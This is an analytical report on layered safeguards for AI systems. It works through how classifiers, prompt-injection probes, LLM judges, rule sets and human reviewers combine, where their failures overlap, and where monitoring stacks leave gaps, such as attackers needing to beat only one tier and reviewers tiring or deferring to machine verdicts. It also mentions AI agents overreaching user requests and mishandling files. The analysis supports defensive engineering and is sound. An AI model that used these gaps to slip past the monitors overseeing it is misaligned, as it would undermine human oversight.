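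We can infer much less about false alarms from the figures. If the stages raised false alarms independently, the second would wrongly flag about 4.7% of harmless actions when run alone. If its solo rate is instead close to 0.4%, nearly all its false alarms overlap with the first stage's. The figures fit both possibilities, because the second stage never runs on the 91.5% of harmless actions that the first one passes. Any cascade has this problem in normal operation, so a developer who wants to measure the overlap has to run the second stage on a sample of the passed cases as well.

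Before these two stages, auto mode exempts some actions from the classifier, including file reads and edits inside the user's project. The exemption list and the classifier are conjunctive, since a dangerous action on the list runs regardless of what the classifier would have decided. Users can add their own exemptions, and many had exempted all shell commands. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules because they would let the commands most able to cause damage bypass the classifier.

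Auto mode also has a probe that looks for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or file to hijack the agent. The probe and the classifier form an OR relation, because the classifier can block a harmful action even if the probe missed the injection behind it. Anthropic argues that getting past both is much harder than getting past either, and points out that the classifier never receives the text that hijacked the agent. But the probe only adds a warning to what the agent reads, so its side of the OR relation is itself an AND relation, which works only if the probe detects the injection and the agent acts on the warning.

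A later experiment shows how much the choice of rule matters for the same two layers. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their approval prompts. The testers blocked 143 of these commands and auto mode blocked 937. Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers missed, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode missed.

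| Who has to flag the command | Dangerous commands missed |
|---|---|
| Auto mode only | 116 (11%) |
| Either auto mode or the human (OR) | 110 (10%) |
| Both auto mode and the human (AND) | 916 (87%) |

Anthropic tested auto mode and the reviewers separately, not in combination. A company that required reviewers like these to confirm auto mode's flags before blocking a command would have lost most of its protection, while one that let either of them block it would have gained slightly. These commands were easy for the classifier to recognise. Anthropic reports that the classifier missed 12% of the attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed to defeat it, and 7% after improvements.

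### OpenAI's two-tier monitoring

OpenAI's monitoring for biology combines conjunctive and disjunctive relations. The GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, describes a fast classifier that decides whether a text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model decides whether the content is dangerous. These two tiers are conjunctive, because a dangerous text that the first doesn't recognise as biology never reaches the second.

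The card gives only the miss rate of each stage alone. The topic classifier missed 4% of biology texts, and the reasoning model missed 16.2% of dangerous ones. Under the AND rule, the pair's miss rate would be between 16.2%, if the misses overlap fully, and 20.2%, if they don't overlap at all. If the misses were independent, it would be 19.6%. The range is narrow enough that a reader could roughly estimate the pair's miss rate without knowing the correlation.

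Even these limits are uncertain, because OpenAI measured the two rates on different texts and chose hard ones for the reasoning model, including jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version. The 4% also refers to biology in general, and the classifier might recognise dangerous biology more or less easily than a question about photosynthesis.

The card's only measure of false alarms is precision, the share of a layer's flags that were correct. This was 73.7% for the topic classifier and 64.7% for the reasoning model. Precision depends on how many harmful texts the test set contained, so it can't be converted into a false-alarm rate without that number.

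The first tier also protects some users from false alarms much better than others. When someone asks about cooking, the system blocks the answer only if both tiers err. But the topic classifier is supposed to flag a biologist's harmless question, and usually will, so the biologist relies almost entirely on the reasoning model to prevent a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues point out that their first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead of a topic, which may spread false alarms differently across users.

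The two-tier check runs several times per exchange, on the user's messages, on calls to external tools and on the final answer. These scans are disjunctive, because a scan of the answer can catch what a scan of the prompt missed. OpenAI writes that an attacker would have to get past the model's refusals and "all layers of system protection". This is right if each scan counts as a layer, but within a scan, an attacker only has to get past one of the two tiers.

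By July 2026, when it released GPT-5.6, OpenAI had added a third level to this structure. The first tier now contains several topic classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, and a flag from any of them sends the text to the second tier. The classifiers stand in an OR relation to each other and in an AND relation to the reasoning model:

(topic classifier 1 OR topic classifier 2 OR …) AND reasoning model

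Adding topic classifiers can reduce only the first tier's misses. With the GPT-5 figures, cutting those from 4% to 1% would change the possible range of the pair's miss rate from 16.2–20.2% to 16.2–17.2%. More classifiers could not bring it below 16.2%, because the same second-tier model must still confirm every flag.

The GPT-5.6 card reports how often the complete check catches harmful content in prompts, in answers and overall, on a deliberately difficult test set. The table converts these figures to miss rates and also gives the miss rate expected if the scans were independent.

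| | Prompt scan misses | Answer scan misses | Overall misses | Both miss, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 19.4% | 5.1% |

OpenAI doesn't define "overall", but the most natural reading is that a case counts as caught if either scan flags it. It can't be an average, since it is better than both scans in each row. On that reading, adding the prompt scan to the answer scan halves the misses in biology but barely changes them in cybersecurity, where the scans almost always miss the same cases. In both rows, multiplying the two scans' miss rates would give about a quarter of the actual combined rate.

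OpenAI kept this design for GPT-6 Astra and added the monitor for misaligned behaviour, which can pause or end a conversation without confirmation from another layer. The monitor is therefore in an OR relation with the rest of the stack, although its main purpose is to catch a different kind of harm. For some requests that developers send through OpenAI's API, however, the monitor can send an alert but can't pause the conversation. The alert prevents harm only if someone reads it and acts, so in these cases the monitor is the first step of an AND chain.

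### From a flag to a ban

Account enforcement is a longer chain of this kind. At OpenAI, an account whose activity crosses a risk threshold may go to a deeper automated review, and in some cases to a human. The company can then restrict, suspend or ban the account. Detection, escalation, decision and action must all succeed, so these stages are conjunctive.

Long AND chains miss many dangerous accounts. If each of the four steps fails for 10% of these accounts, the chain fails for 34% of them when the failures are independent, but only 10% when the steps all fail on the same accounts. An innocent user, however, loses an account only if detection, escalation and decision all go wrong. If each goes wrong for 10% of innocent users, 0.1% of them lose their accounts when the errors are independent, and 10% do when the errors overlap fully.

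Enforcement and real-time blocking are disjunctive when they rely on different monitors, because a ban can stop someone whose request got through. OpenAI's enforcement starts with flags from its monitoring systems. If the monitor that failed to block a request is also the one that should have flagged the account, a single miss defeats both layers.

Enforcement is more useful against a series of attempts than against a single one. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got past every layer around GPT-5. OpenAI responded that developing it would in practice have set off many flags and eventually led to a ban. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on the attacker's failed attempts, so it doesn't cover someone who arrives with a working jailbreak developed elsewhere.

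### One pipeline with both relations

Consider an invented pipeline with two paths. On path A, a screen forwards suspicious cases to a strong classifier, and both have to flag a case to block it. Path B is an output classifier that can block on its own. The stack blocks a case if either path does:

(screen AND strong classifier) OR output classifier

| Layer | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
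| Screen (path A) | 4% | 10% |
| Strong classifier (path A) | 15% | 5% |
| Output classifier (path B) | 20% | 1% |

If all three err independently, the screen and the strong classifier both catch a given harmful case 81.6% of the time (0.96 × 0.85). Path A therefore misses 18.4% of harmful cases. Path B misses a fifth of those, so the stack misses 3.7% overall.

Suppose the screen misses only cases that the strong classifier would also have missed. This overlap inside path A helps a little. It lowers path A's miss rate to 15%, the same as the strong classifier's own rate, and the stack's miss rate to 3.0%.

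If path B also misses everything that path A misses, the stack misses the full 15%. The output classifier still catches 80% of harmful cases when measured alone, but path A already catches all of those. This overlap makes the stack's misses five times as common as they would be if the two paths' misses were independent.

For false alarms, both effects reverse. With independent errors, path A wrongly blocks 10% × 5%, or 0.5%, of harmless cases, and the whole stack blocks about 1.5%. If the screen also flags every harmless case that the strong classifier wrongly flags, path A's rate rises to 5% and the stack's to almost 6%. But overlap between the paths lowers the stack's rate. If path A's rate is 0.5% and path B wrongly flags all the same cases, the stack's rate is the same as path B's, 1%.

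| Overlap inside path A | Overlap between A and B | Stack's misses | Stack's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Chance | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Full | Chance | 3.0% | 5.95% |
| Chance | Full | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| Full | Full | 15% | 5% |

Each row uses the same overlap for harmful and harmless cases. The second row has the fewest misses and the most false alarms, while the third has the most misses and the fewest false alarms. Ideally, the developer would get the second row's misses and the third row's false alarms. For that, misses would have to overlap inside path A but not between the paths, and false alarms would have to overlap between the paths but not inside path A.

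These four goals differ in importance. Overlapping misses inside path A lower the overall miss rate by 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points, while overlapping misses between the paths raise it by 12 to 15. Overlapping false alarms inside path A raise the overall false-alarm rate by 4 to 4.5 points, while overlap between the paths lowers it by at most one. A developer with limited time should first check whether the two paths miss the same harmful cases, and then whether the screen and the strong classifier wrongly flag the same harmless ones.

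The second check also shows whether the strong classifier is worth having. Without the classifier, the screen would block cases on its own, and under independence the stack would miss only 0.8% of harmful cases but block 10.9% of harmless ones. Adding the classifier raises misses to 3.7% and cuts false alarms to 1.5%. If the classifier's false alarms all fall on cases that the screen also flags, misses rise by the same amount, but false alarms fall only to about 6%.

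## What changes when one of the stages is a human reviewer?

A human reviewer can confirm what a machine has flagged or look for what it has missed. The two jobs call for opposite patterns of overlap between the reviewer's errors and the machine's. Reviewers' error rates also change with the machine's verdicts and the number of cases it sends, so their error rates when working alone are a less reliable guide to their performance in the stack than they are for classifiers.

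### Confirming flags and finding misses

If a company blocks a request only after a reviewer confirms the machine's flag, the reviewer and the machine are in an AND relation, so the reviewer should recognise the same harmful cases as the machine. A reviewer who samples the traffic that the machine passed is in an OR relation with it, and helps only by catching harmful cases that the machine missed.

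A team that is good at confirming auto mode's blocks may be bad at finding its misses, and vice versa. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the testers were poor at confirming blocks and even worse at finding misses. They blocked 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%). They never saw auto mode's verdicts, so something about the commands themselves must have made the same ones hard for both.

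People who carefully review an AI agent's code may still be careless about approving its actions. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without a close look. The sample wasn't representative, and people may describe their habits inaccurately.

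### How a visible verdict creates correlation

Reviewers who see the machine's verdict before deciding may adopt it, a tendency known as automation bias. They then repeat some of the machine's mistakes that they would have avoided on their own.

Researchers at City University in London studied this in breast screening, using a computer aid that marks possible cancers on a mammogram before a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, had modelled the reader and the aid as one system whose reliability depends on whether the two fail together. A clinical trial with 50 readers found that the aid made no significant difference to their average accuracy. But the aid missed only about 16 of the trial's cancers, too few to show what readers do when it fails.

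In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore put together 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the aid had missed. The aid had marked nothing on 9 of those and only the wrong places on the other 11. Twenty readers judged the cases with the aid's marks and missed far more cancers than expected. To find out whether the cases were just hard, the researchers then gave the same films, without the marks, to 19 other readers.

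| What the aid did | Cancers missed by readers with the aid | Cancers missed by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 19% | 10% |
| Marked only the wrong places | 47% | 34% |
| Marked nothing | 79% | 54% |

When the aid was silent, readers who had it missed 79% of cancers, compared with 54% for unaided readers. Six experienced readers looked at the films again, knowing where the cancers were, and the researchers used their answers to classify six cancers as probably undetectable. Excluding those, the miss rates were 67% with the aid and 46% without it.

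The cases were hard even for unaided readers, who missed many more of the cancers that the aid had missed than of those it had marked. The errors were therefore correlated before anyone saw a mark. From the rates in the table, phi between the aid's misses and the readers' was about 0.33 for readers without the aid and 0.40 for readers with it. The difference was larger in the share of all 30 cancers that both the aid and the reader missed, which was 29% without the marks and 41% with them.

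The researchers planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random. Readers with the aid also missed more of the cancers it had marked correctly, which suggests that they may have been somewhat weaker readers, although that nine-point gap was not statistically significant. If weaker reading explains the whole gap, and also accounts for nine of the 25 points on the unmarked cancers, the other 16 points remain unexplained. The readers also had no warning that the aid would miss two thirds of the cancers in this set, compared with about a third or less in the trial they had already taken part in.

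A later experiment avoided the problem of comparing different readers. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Wrong suggestions were much more common than they should be in a working product, so these figures don't predict error rates in a clinic.

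Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. Readers may have searched less thoroughly when there were no marks, or they may have noticed something suspicious and taken the lack of a mark as a sign that it was harmless. Neither response is obviously foolish, because the aid placed about two marks on an average case, most of them irrelevant, so a film with no marks was more likely to be normal. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) argues that even the term "over-reliance" may reflect a misunderstanding of what these users are doing.

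Whatever the reason, this changes how the two layers combine. They should combine as an OR, with the reader searching the whole film and the aid's marks drawing attention to anything the reader overlooked. If the reader assumes that unmarked areas are clear, the layers combine as an AND, because a cancer leads to a recall only if the aid marks it and the reader agrees.

Warnings may not prevent this. The readers had already been trained to look at the films before the marks. In experiments reported in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, telling people about the drawbacks of such an aid made no difference at first, though a stronger warning reduced over-reliance. Having reviewers record a decision before they see the machine's output is probably safer.

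A reviewer who samples an AI system's unflagged traffic knows that the system passed every case. A company could hide this by mixing flagged and unflagged cases in the same queue without labels. A reviewer who sees only flagged cases can't avoid knowing that they were flagged, and the risk there is different. Reviewers who go along with the flags will keep most of the system's correct catches but also its false alarms, which defeats the purpose of the review. The mammography readers did not do this. They wrongly recalled 8% of the healthy patients whose films the aid had marked, while unaided readers recalled 13% of the same patients.

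### Alarm volume and review capacity

A cascade can tolerate many false alarms from its first stage only if the next stage can check everything it receives, and a team of human reviewers often can't.

Suppose a system receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. A screen catches 90 of the harmful ones and raises false alarms on 1% of the harmless ones. It sends 10,089 requests to human reviewers, who have time for 2,000. If they pick at random, they read about 18 of the 90 harmful requests. If they also miss a tenth of the harmful requests they read, they block 16. If everything unread goes through, the stack misses 84% of harmful requests, even though the screen and the reviewers each miss only 10% of the harmful requests they check.

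The table compares this with two screens that raise fewer false alarms.

| | Original screen | Fewer false alarms | Fewer false alarms, more misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen's false-alarm rate | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Screen's miss rate | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Requests flagged | 10,089 | 2,090 | 2,070 |
| Harmful requests that reviewers read | 18 | 86 | 68 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 16 | 78 | 61 |

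The screen in the last column misses three times as many harmful requests as the original screen, but its stack blocks almost four times as many as the original stack because reviewers get to nearly everything the screen flags. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise treats "the queue budget" as "part of the operating point" when reviewing the actions of AI agents.

The company could instead block every flagged request that nobody has time to read. With the original screen, the stack would then stop about 88 of the 100 harmful requests, but also about 8,000 harmless ones that no human had read. The company could also review the highest-scoring flags first, which would help to the extent that the screen scores harmful requests higher than harmless ones.

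The reviewers could try to read all 10,089 requests by spending a fifth as long on each. This would help only if they still caught more than 18% of the harmful ones, and they might not. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At 5%, the reviewers would catch four or five of the 90 harmful requests.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this kind of fatigue with 125 actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25 actions, then became less reliable with each one after that. When the system sent every action for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only 64% of the actions, the share fell to 42%, even though some dangerous actions then ran without review. Turan stresses that this result follows from the assumption about fatigue, so it shows that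 more review can reduce safety, but not that it does in practice.

Rarity may be as much of a problem as volume. In the example, only one flagged request in 112 is harmful, so a reviewer who approves everything is right more than 99% of the time. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes how people who label data miss more of the cases they are looking for when those cases are rare. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval. Plans probably deserve rejection more often than single commands, but the contrast suggests people can still be critical when the question isn't routine.

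False alarms therefore affect how much the stack misses. The formula for the joint error rate leaves this out because it uses a fixed error rate for each layer, while a reviewer's miss rate depends partly on how many false alarms the previous layer raises. A company that tests its reviewers on a short queue in which half the cases are harmful will probably underestimate how much they miss at work. It could get a better estimate by planting known harmful cases in the real queue, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands.

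Reviewers who sample unflagged traffic face an even greater imbalance. In the example, the screen passes 10 harmful requests among about 990,000. A random daily sample of 2,000 would include one of them about once every fifty days. The sample would also give a poor estimate of how many harmful requests get through, since finding none in 2,000 is compatible with as many as 1,500 in the day's unflagged traffic. For this review to add much protection, reviewers need a way to choose requests that doesn't rely on the original screen.

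Pinterest has a similar problem measuring how often users see content that breaks its rules, because many harms go unreported. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates this from daily samples of everything viewed. Human review had made these studies slow and expensive, so the company uses machine learning to help choose the sample and a language model to label it. This makes frequent measurement affordable, but the labelling model may miss the same violations as the automated filters it is supposed to check.

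### How to count an escalation

Yang's study included a judge that often escalated AI agents' actions to a human. Yang calculated every result under both ways of counting those escalations, and five conclusions changed depending on which was used.

| | "Review" counts as caught | "Review" counts as not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's solo miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Phi between its misses and those of the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
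| Harmful actions it caught that three other judges all missed | 21 | 13 |
| Comparisons in which a rule set plus a judge did significantly better than two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Apparent benefit of pairing judges from different companies | larger | about half as large |

Yang describes all five as reversals, though in some of them a result only became weaker or stronger. The lenient count always favoured the judge that escalated most. A judge that answered "review" to everything would decide nothing, yet its miss rate under that count would be zero.

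With a human stage added, the true miss rate would lie somewhere between 1.4% and 9.8%. The judge allowed 8 of the 560 harmful actions and escalated 47. If h is the share of escalated harmful actions that go ahead anyway, the judge and the human together have a miss rate of

(8 + 47h) / 560

The lenient count assumes that reviewers wrongly approve none of these actions (h = 0), and the strict count assumes that they approve all of them (h = 1). If they approved a tenth, the miss rate would be 2.3%. If they did no better than Anthropic's testers, who approved 86% of the dangerous commands, the miss rate would be 8.7%. Yang's study had no human stage, so we can't tell from it which figure is closer.

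Both counts can be far from the actual miss rate when one stage is a human. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. For 44 participants, a model decided which actions to allow and which to escalate to them. It escalated all seven, so the miss rate was 0% by the lenient count and 100% by the strict one. The participants approved 142 of the resulting 308 prompts, so the actual miss rate was 46%.

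Some of those approvals were probably reasonable. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would mind. Excluding that action, the approval rate is 40%. But the model's filtering doesn't seem to have made people more careful. In another group, participants had to approve all 18 actions instead of 10, and they let through 40% of the unrequested ones. A third group wrote their own rules in advance and mostly chose to have the assistant ask them each time. When it asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time.

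Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to h. In one user study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident in their decisions, but didn't make those decisions meaningfully more accurate.

Sometimes there is no human stage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

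If nobody is there to answer an escalation, how it counts depends on what the system does by default. Anthropic's Claude Code ends the process when it is running unattended and its classifier has blocked too many actions, since there is no user to ask. An escalation that stops the work counts as a catch if the action was harmful and as a false alarm if it was harmless. If a system carries on when nobody answers, an escalated harmful action counts as a miss.

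## Do the layers of AI systems fail on the same cases, and why?

When Yang tested layers that check AI agents' actions, language-model judges missed many of the same harmful actions, even when different companies had built them. A set of fixed rules and a judge mostly missed different actions. The judges probably shared misses partly because some harmful actions are hard for any language model to recognise.

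### How difficulty makes independent layers fail together

Two layers can fail together even if they share no code, training data or designers, simply because some cases are harder than others.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, explain this for two systems that watch the same computer network for attacks. In this report's terms, their equation is

**P(A and B both miss) = QA × QB + cov(θA, θB)**

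Here θA(x) is the probability that layer A misses a particular harmful case x, so it measures how difficult x is for A. QA is the average of θA over all harmful cases, weighted by how often each case arrives, so it is A's miss rate when it runs alone. θB and QB are the same quantities for layer B. The covariance is positive if the cases that are difficult for A tend to be difficult for B.

The equation assumes that the layers err independently on any single case x, so the probability that both miss it is θA(x) × θB(x). The joint miss rate is the average of this product over all cases. By the definition of covariance, that average equals the product of the two layers' individual miss rates plus the covariance of θA and θB.

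Suppose a stack receives 1,000 harmful requests, 800 in English and 200 in a language that is rare in the training data of layers A and B. Each layer misses 5% of the English requests and 30% of those in the other language, and neither layer's verdict on a request affects the other's.

| | English (800) | Rare language (200) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| B misses | 40 | 60 | 100 |
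| Both miss | 2 | 18 | 20 |

Each layer misses 10% of requests on its own, so multiplying the rates predicts 10 joint misses per 1,000 requests. The actual number is 20, although the layers are independent within each language. If A misses a request, the chance that it was in the rare language rises from 20% to 60%, which raises the chance that B misses it too from 10% to 20%.

A layer C built for the rare language could replace B. C misses none of the 200 rare-language requests but 100 of the 800 English ones, so its solo miss rate is also 10%. A misses 5% of English requests, so A and C both miss 5 of those 100, which is half the 10 predicted by multiplying their solo miss rates. The covariance between difficulty for A and difficulty for C is negative because rare-language requests are hard for A but easy for C.

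Eckhardt and Lee introduced the idea of difficulty in 1985 to explain why programs written by separate teams fail on the same inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) sets out Eckhardt and Lee's argument. If two teams work in the same way, an input that is difficult for one is, on average, equally difficult for the other. The covariance between the two teams' difficulties is then the variance of difficulty across inputs, which can't be negative. The programs will therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, unless all inputs are equally difficult.

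In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that work in different ways, for example because a manager requires different programming languages. Each team then has its own difficult inputs, and the covariance can be negative, as it is for A and C. But Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They also warned that a very different second method may be so much worse than the first that using the first method twice would give a better system.

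In these models, the probability of failing on a given input comes from how the program was written, since another programmer might have made a different mistake. A language model can also give different verdicts on the same case. When Yang had three judges re-judge about 100 actions one by one instead of in batches, they switched between flagging an action and passing it in 6% to 12% of cases.

Nobody can know a layer's miss probability on every possible case, but a developer can measure its miss rate on different types of case. Littlewood and Strigini show how to use those rates to limit the joint miss rate, which within each type can't exceed the better layer's rate. A and C can therefore both miss at most 5% of the English requests and none of the others, or 4% of all requests. The overall solo rates would only limit the joint rate to 10%. The 4% limit holds even if the layers' misses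 overlap fully within each language.

Harmless cases vary in difficulty too. A toxicology student's homework question or a script that deletes old backups may look suspicious to most layers, so false alarms should also tend to overlap. Unless a developer acts to prevent it, we should expect both kinds of error to be positively correlated across layers. Compared with independent errors, this means fewer misses under the AND rule and fewer false alarms under the OR rule, but more false alarms under AND and more misses under OR.

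### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of independence is in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program to the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with one another.

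Each program first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases and compared their results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

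Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot to check for 180 degrees. This mistake caused one program to fail on 231 cases and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

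The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so having the same teachers doesn't explain the overlap. About half of all the faults affected more than one program. One explanation they suggest is that ordinary testing catches the mistakes only one programmer makes and misses those that come from difficult parts of the problem. If so, the correlation between programs could rise as testing improves each one.

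Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs, deciding by majority vote, were still on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than the best single programs, so the average is a poor predictor of any particular group's reliability.

These programs were short and mostly written by students with little professional experience, so we can't use the tenfold figure to estimate how much the failures of AI classifiers overlap. But the experiment shows that separate development doesn't guarantee independent failures. This matters for developers who, like OpenAI, train a model's refusals separately from its classifiers in the hope of making their failures less correlated.

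### Rules and judges that check an agent's actions

Yang's study is much closer to a real AI safety stack. It used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as running a command or changing a cloud server's settings. Of these, 560 should have been blocked and 379 were harmless. The other 180 should have triggered only a warning, and Yang left them out of both error counts.

One layer was a set of 174 rules that each search an action's text for a pattern. The other four were language models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three sizes of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). All the layers checked the same actions, so Yang could count the joint misses directly.

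| Layers | Solo miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Actual joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (Haiku and Opus) | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge (Opus) | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

In this table, an escalation to a human counts as a catch. The two judges, Haiku and Opus, both missed the same 29 harmful actions, about five times as many as multiplying their miss rates would predict. The phi correlation between their misses is about 0.43. The rules and Opus shared only 7 misses, close to the predicted number, and their phi is about zero. The rules performed slightly worse than Haiku when tested alone, but they caught many more of the harmful actions that Opus missed.

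To compare stacks with different solo rates, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers that would have the same joint miss rate as the stack, if each had the stack's typical solo rate. The formula is

number of equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the solo miss rates. For two layers, that is the square root of their product. For Haiku and Opus, g is 10.5%, and ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) is about 1.3. Two independent layers would score 2. Two layers that always missed the same cases would score 1, or slightly more if one of them also missed others.

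The next table counts escalations as not stopped, which is the stricter of Yang's two methods.

| Stack | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Three Claude judges | 1.5 |
| All four judges | 1.65 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2.8 |

All four judges missed the same 19 harmful actions, or 3.4% of the total. Multiplying their individual miss rates would predict about 0.03%, which is less than one action. The last row of the table is uncertain because it is based on only two joint misses.

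Together, the three Claude judges let through 32 harmful actions. Adding the rules would have stopped 28 of those, compared with 13 if GPT-5.5 had been added as a fourth judge instead.

A layer's solo miss rate is a poor guide to what it adds to a stack. Yang extended the rules with a package for cloud services, which cut their solo miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when the rules were combined with any three of the judges, the extension did not change which actions the combination stopped. Nearly every action that the package newly caught had already been caught by all four judges.

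Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, raised this possibility for engineering in general. Improving each component may do little to reduce the failures that components share if those differ in kind from the failures that only one component has. One extra package of rules is only one example, but a developer judging by the solo rates would have thought the stack had improved.

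### How far the result for rules and judges carries over

A layer can fail independently and still be weak. Yang's actions came from three collections, and the rules missed about 6% of the harmful actions in two of them. The developers had tuned the rules on one of those two and added rules in response to cases in the other. The third collection covered cloud services, software supply chains and other areas that the rules weren't designed for, and there they missed 46 of 87 harmful actions (52.9%). Even if the rules' misses were fully independent of a judge's, adding the rules would only cut the harmful actions the judge lets through in that collection by about half.

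The near-zero correlation between rules and judges also depends partly on the mix of cases. Within each collection, the rules and the judges seem to have a slight tendency to miss the same actions, though this could be chance. The tendency disappears when the collections are pooled, which implies that the judges did comparatively well on the collection where the rules did worst. As with the English and rare-language requests, the types of case can affect the correlation as much as the layers do. A company whose agents mostly do one kind of work might therefore find more overlap than there is in the pooled figures.

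Before collecting most of the judges' verdicts, Yang set limits on how much association between the rules and the judges would still count as independence. None of the four pairs met the main limit, so Yang doesn't claim that the rules and the judges are independent. Most pairs had only 7 to 14 joint misses, so the study could easily have failed to detect a moderate correlation.

Yang also ran the rules and three judges on 558 risky commands from another team's material, and every layer missed more than half of them. The rules' misses overlapped with a judge's much more than in the main study, but still less than two judges' misses overlapped with each other. On a scale where 0 means full overlap and 1 means independence, the rules and a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 in the main study. Pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19.

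The overlap between judges was more stable than their individual error rates. When Yang collected the verdicts again with fixed model versions, Sonnet missed 21 harmful actions instead of 95, mostly because the new verdicts came from an older version of the model. It also raised 76 false alarms instead of 4. Pairs of judges were still worth only 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers. A developer who updates a model should measure its error rates again, but shouldn't expect the update to make two judges independent.

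Yang reports less evidence about false alarms. A fifth judge, from DeepSeek, and the rules each wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions. Six of these false alarms were the same, compared with about one expected by chance. All six were commands that look like data theft or network probing, which fits the idea that some harmless cases are difficult for very different layers. But the other four judges each shared at most one false alarm with the rules, and six cases are too few to support a general conclusion.

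### How much of the overlap comes from difficulty?

Yang tried to work out how much of the overlap between judges' misses comes from difficult cases. For each pair of judges, Yang scored every harmful action by how many of the other layers missed it, and compared only actions with similar scores. If difficulty explained all the overlap, and the scores measured difficulty well, the pair's misses would be independent among actions with the same score.

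When the other two judges supplied the difficulty scores, difficulty explained 54% of the excess joint misses if escalations counted as catches and 62% if they didn't. When Yang added the rules to the scoring, the figures fell to 32% and 48%. The rules' misses are a poor indicator of which actions are hard for a language model, so including them makes the scores less accurate.

The study therefore can't settle how much of the overlap is due to difficulty. Nor is the unexplained part evidence that the judges share a flaw, because actions with the same rough score can still differ in difficulty. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put the share due to difficulty at 71% for pairs of jailbreak defences that didn't include a guard classifier, although they measured it under attack.

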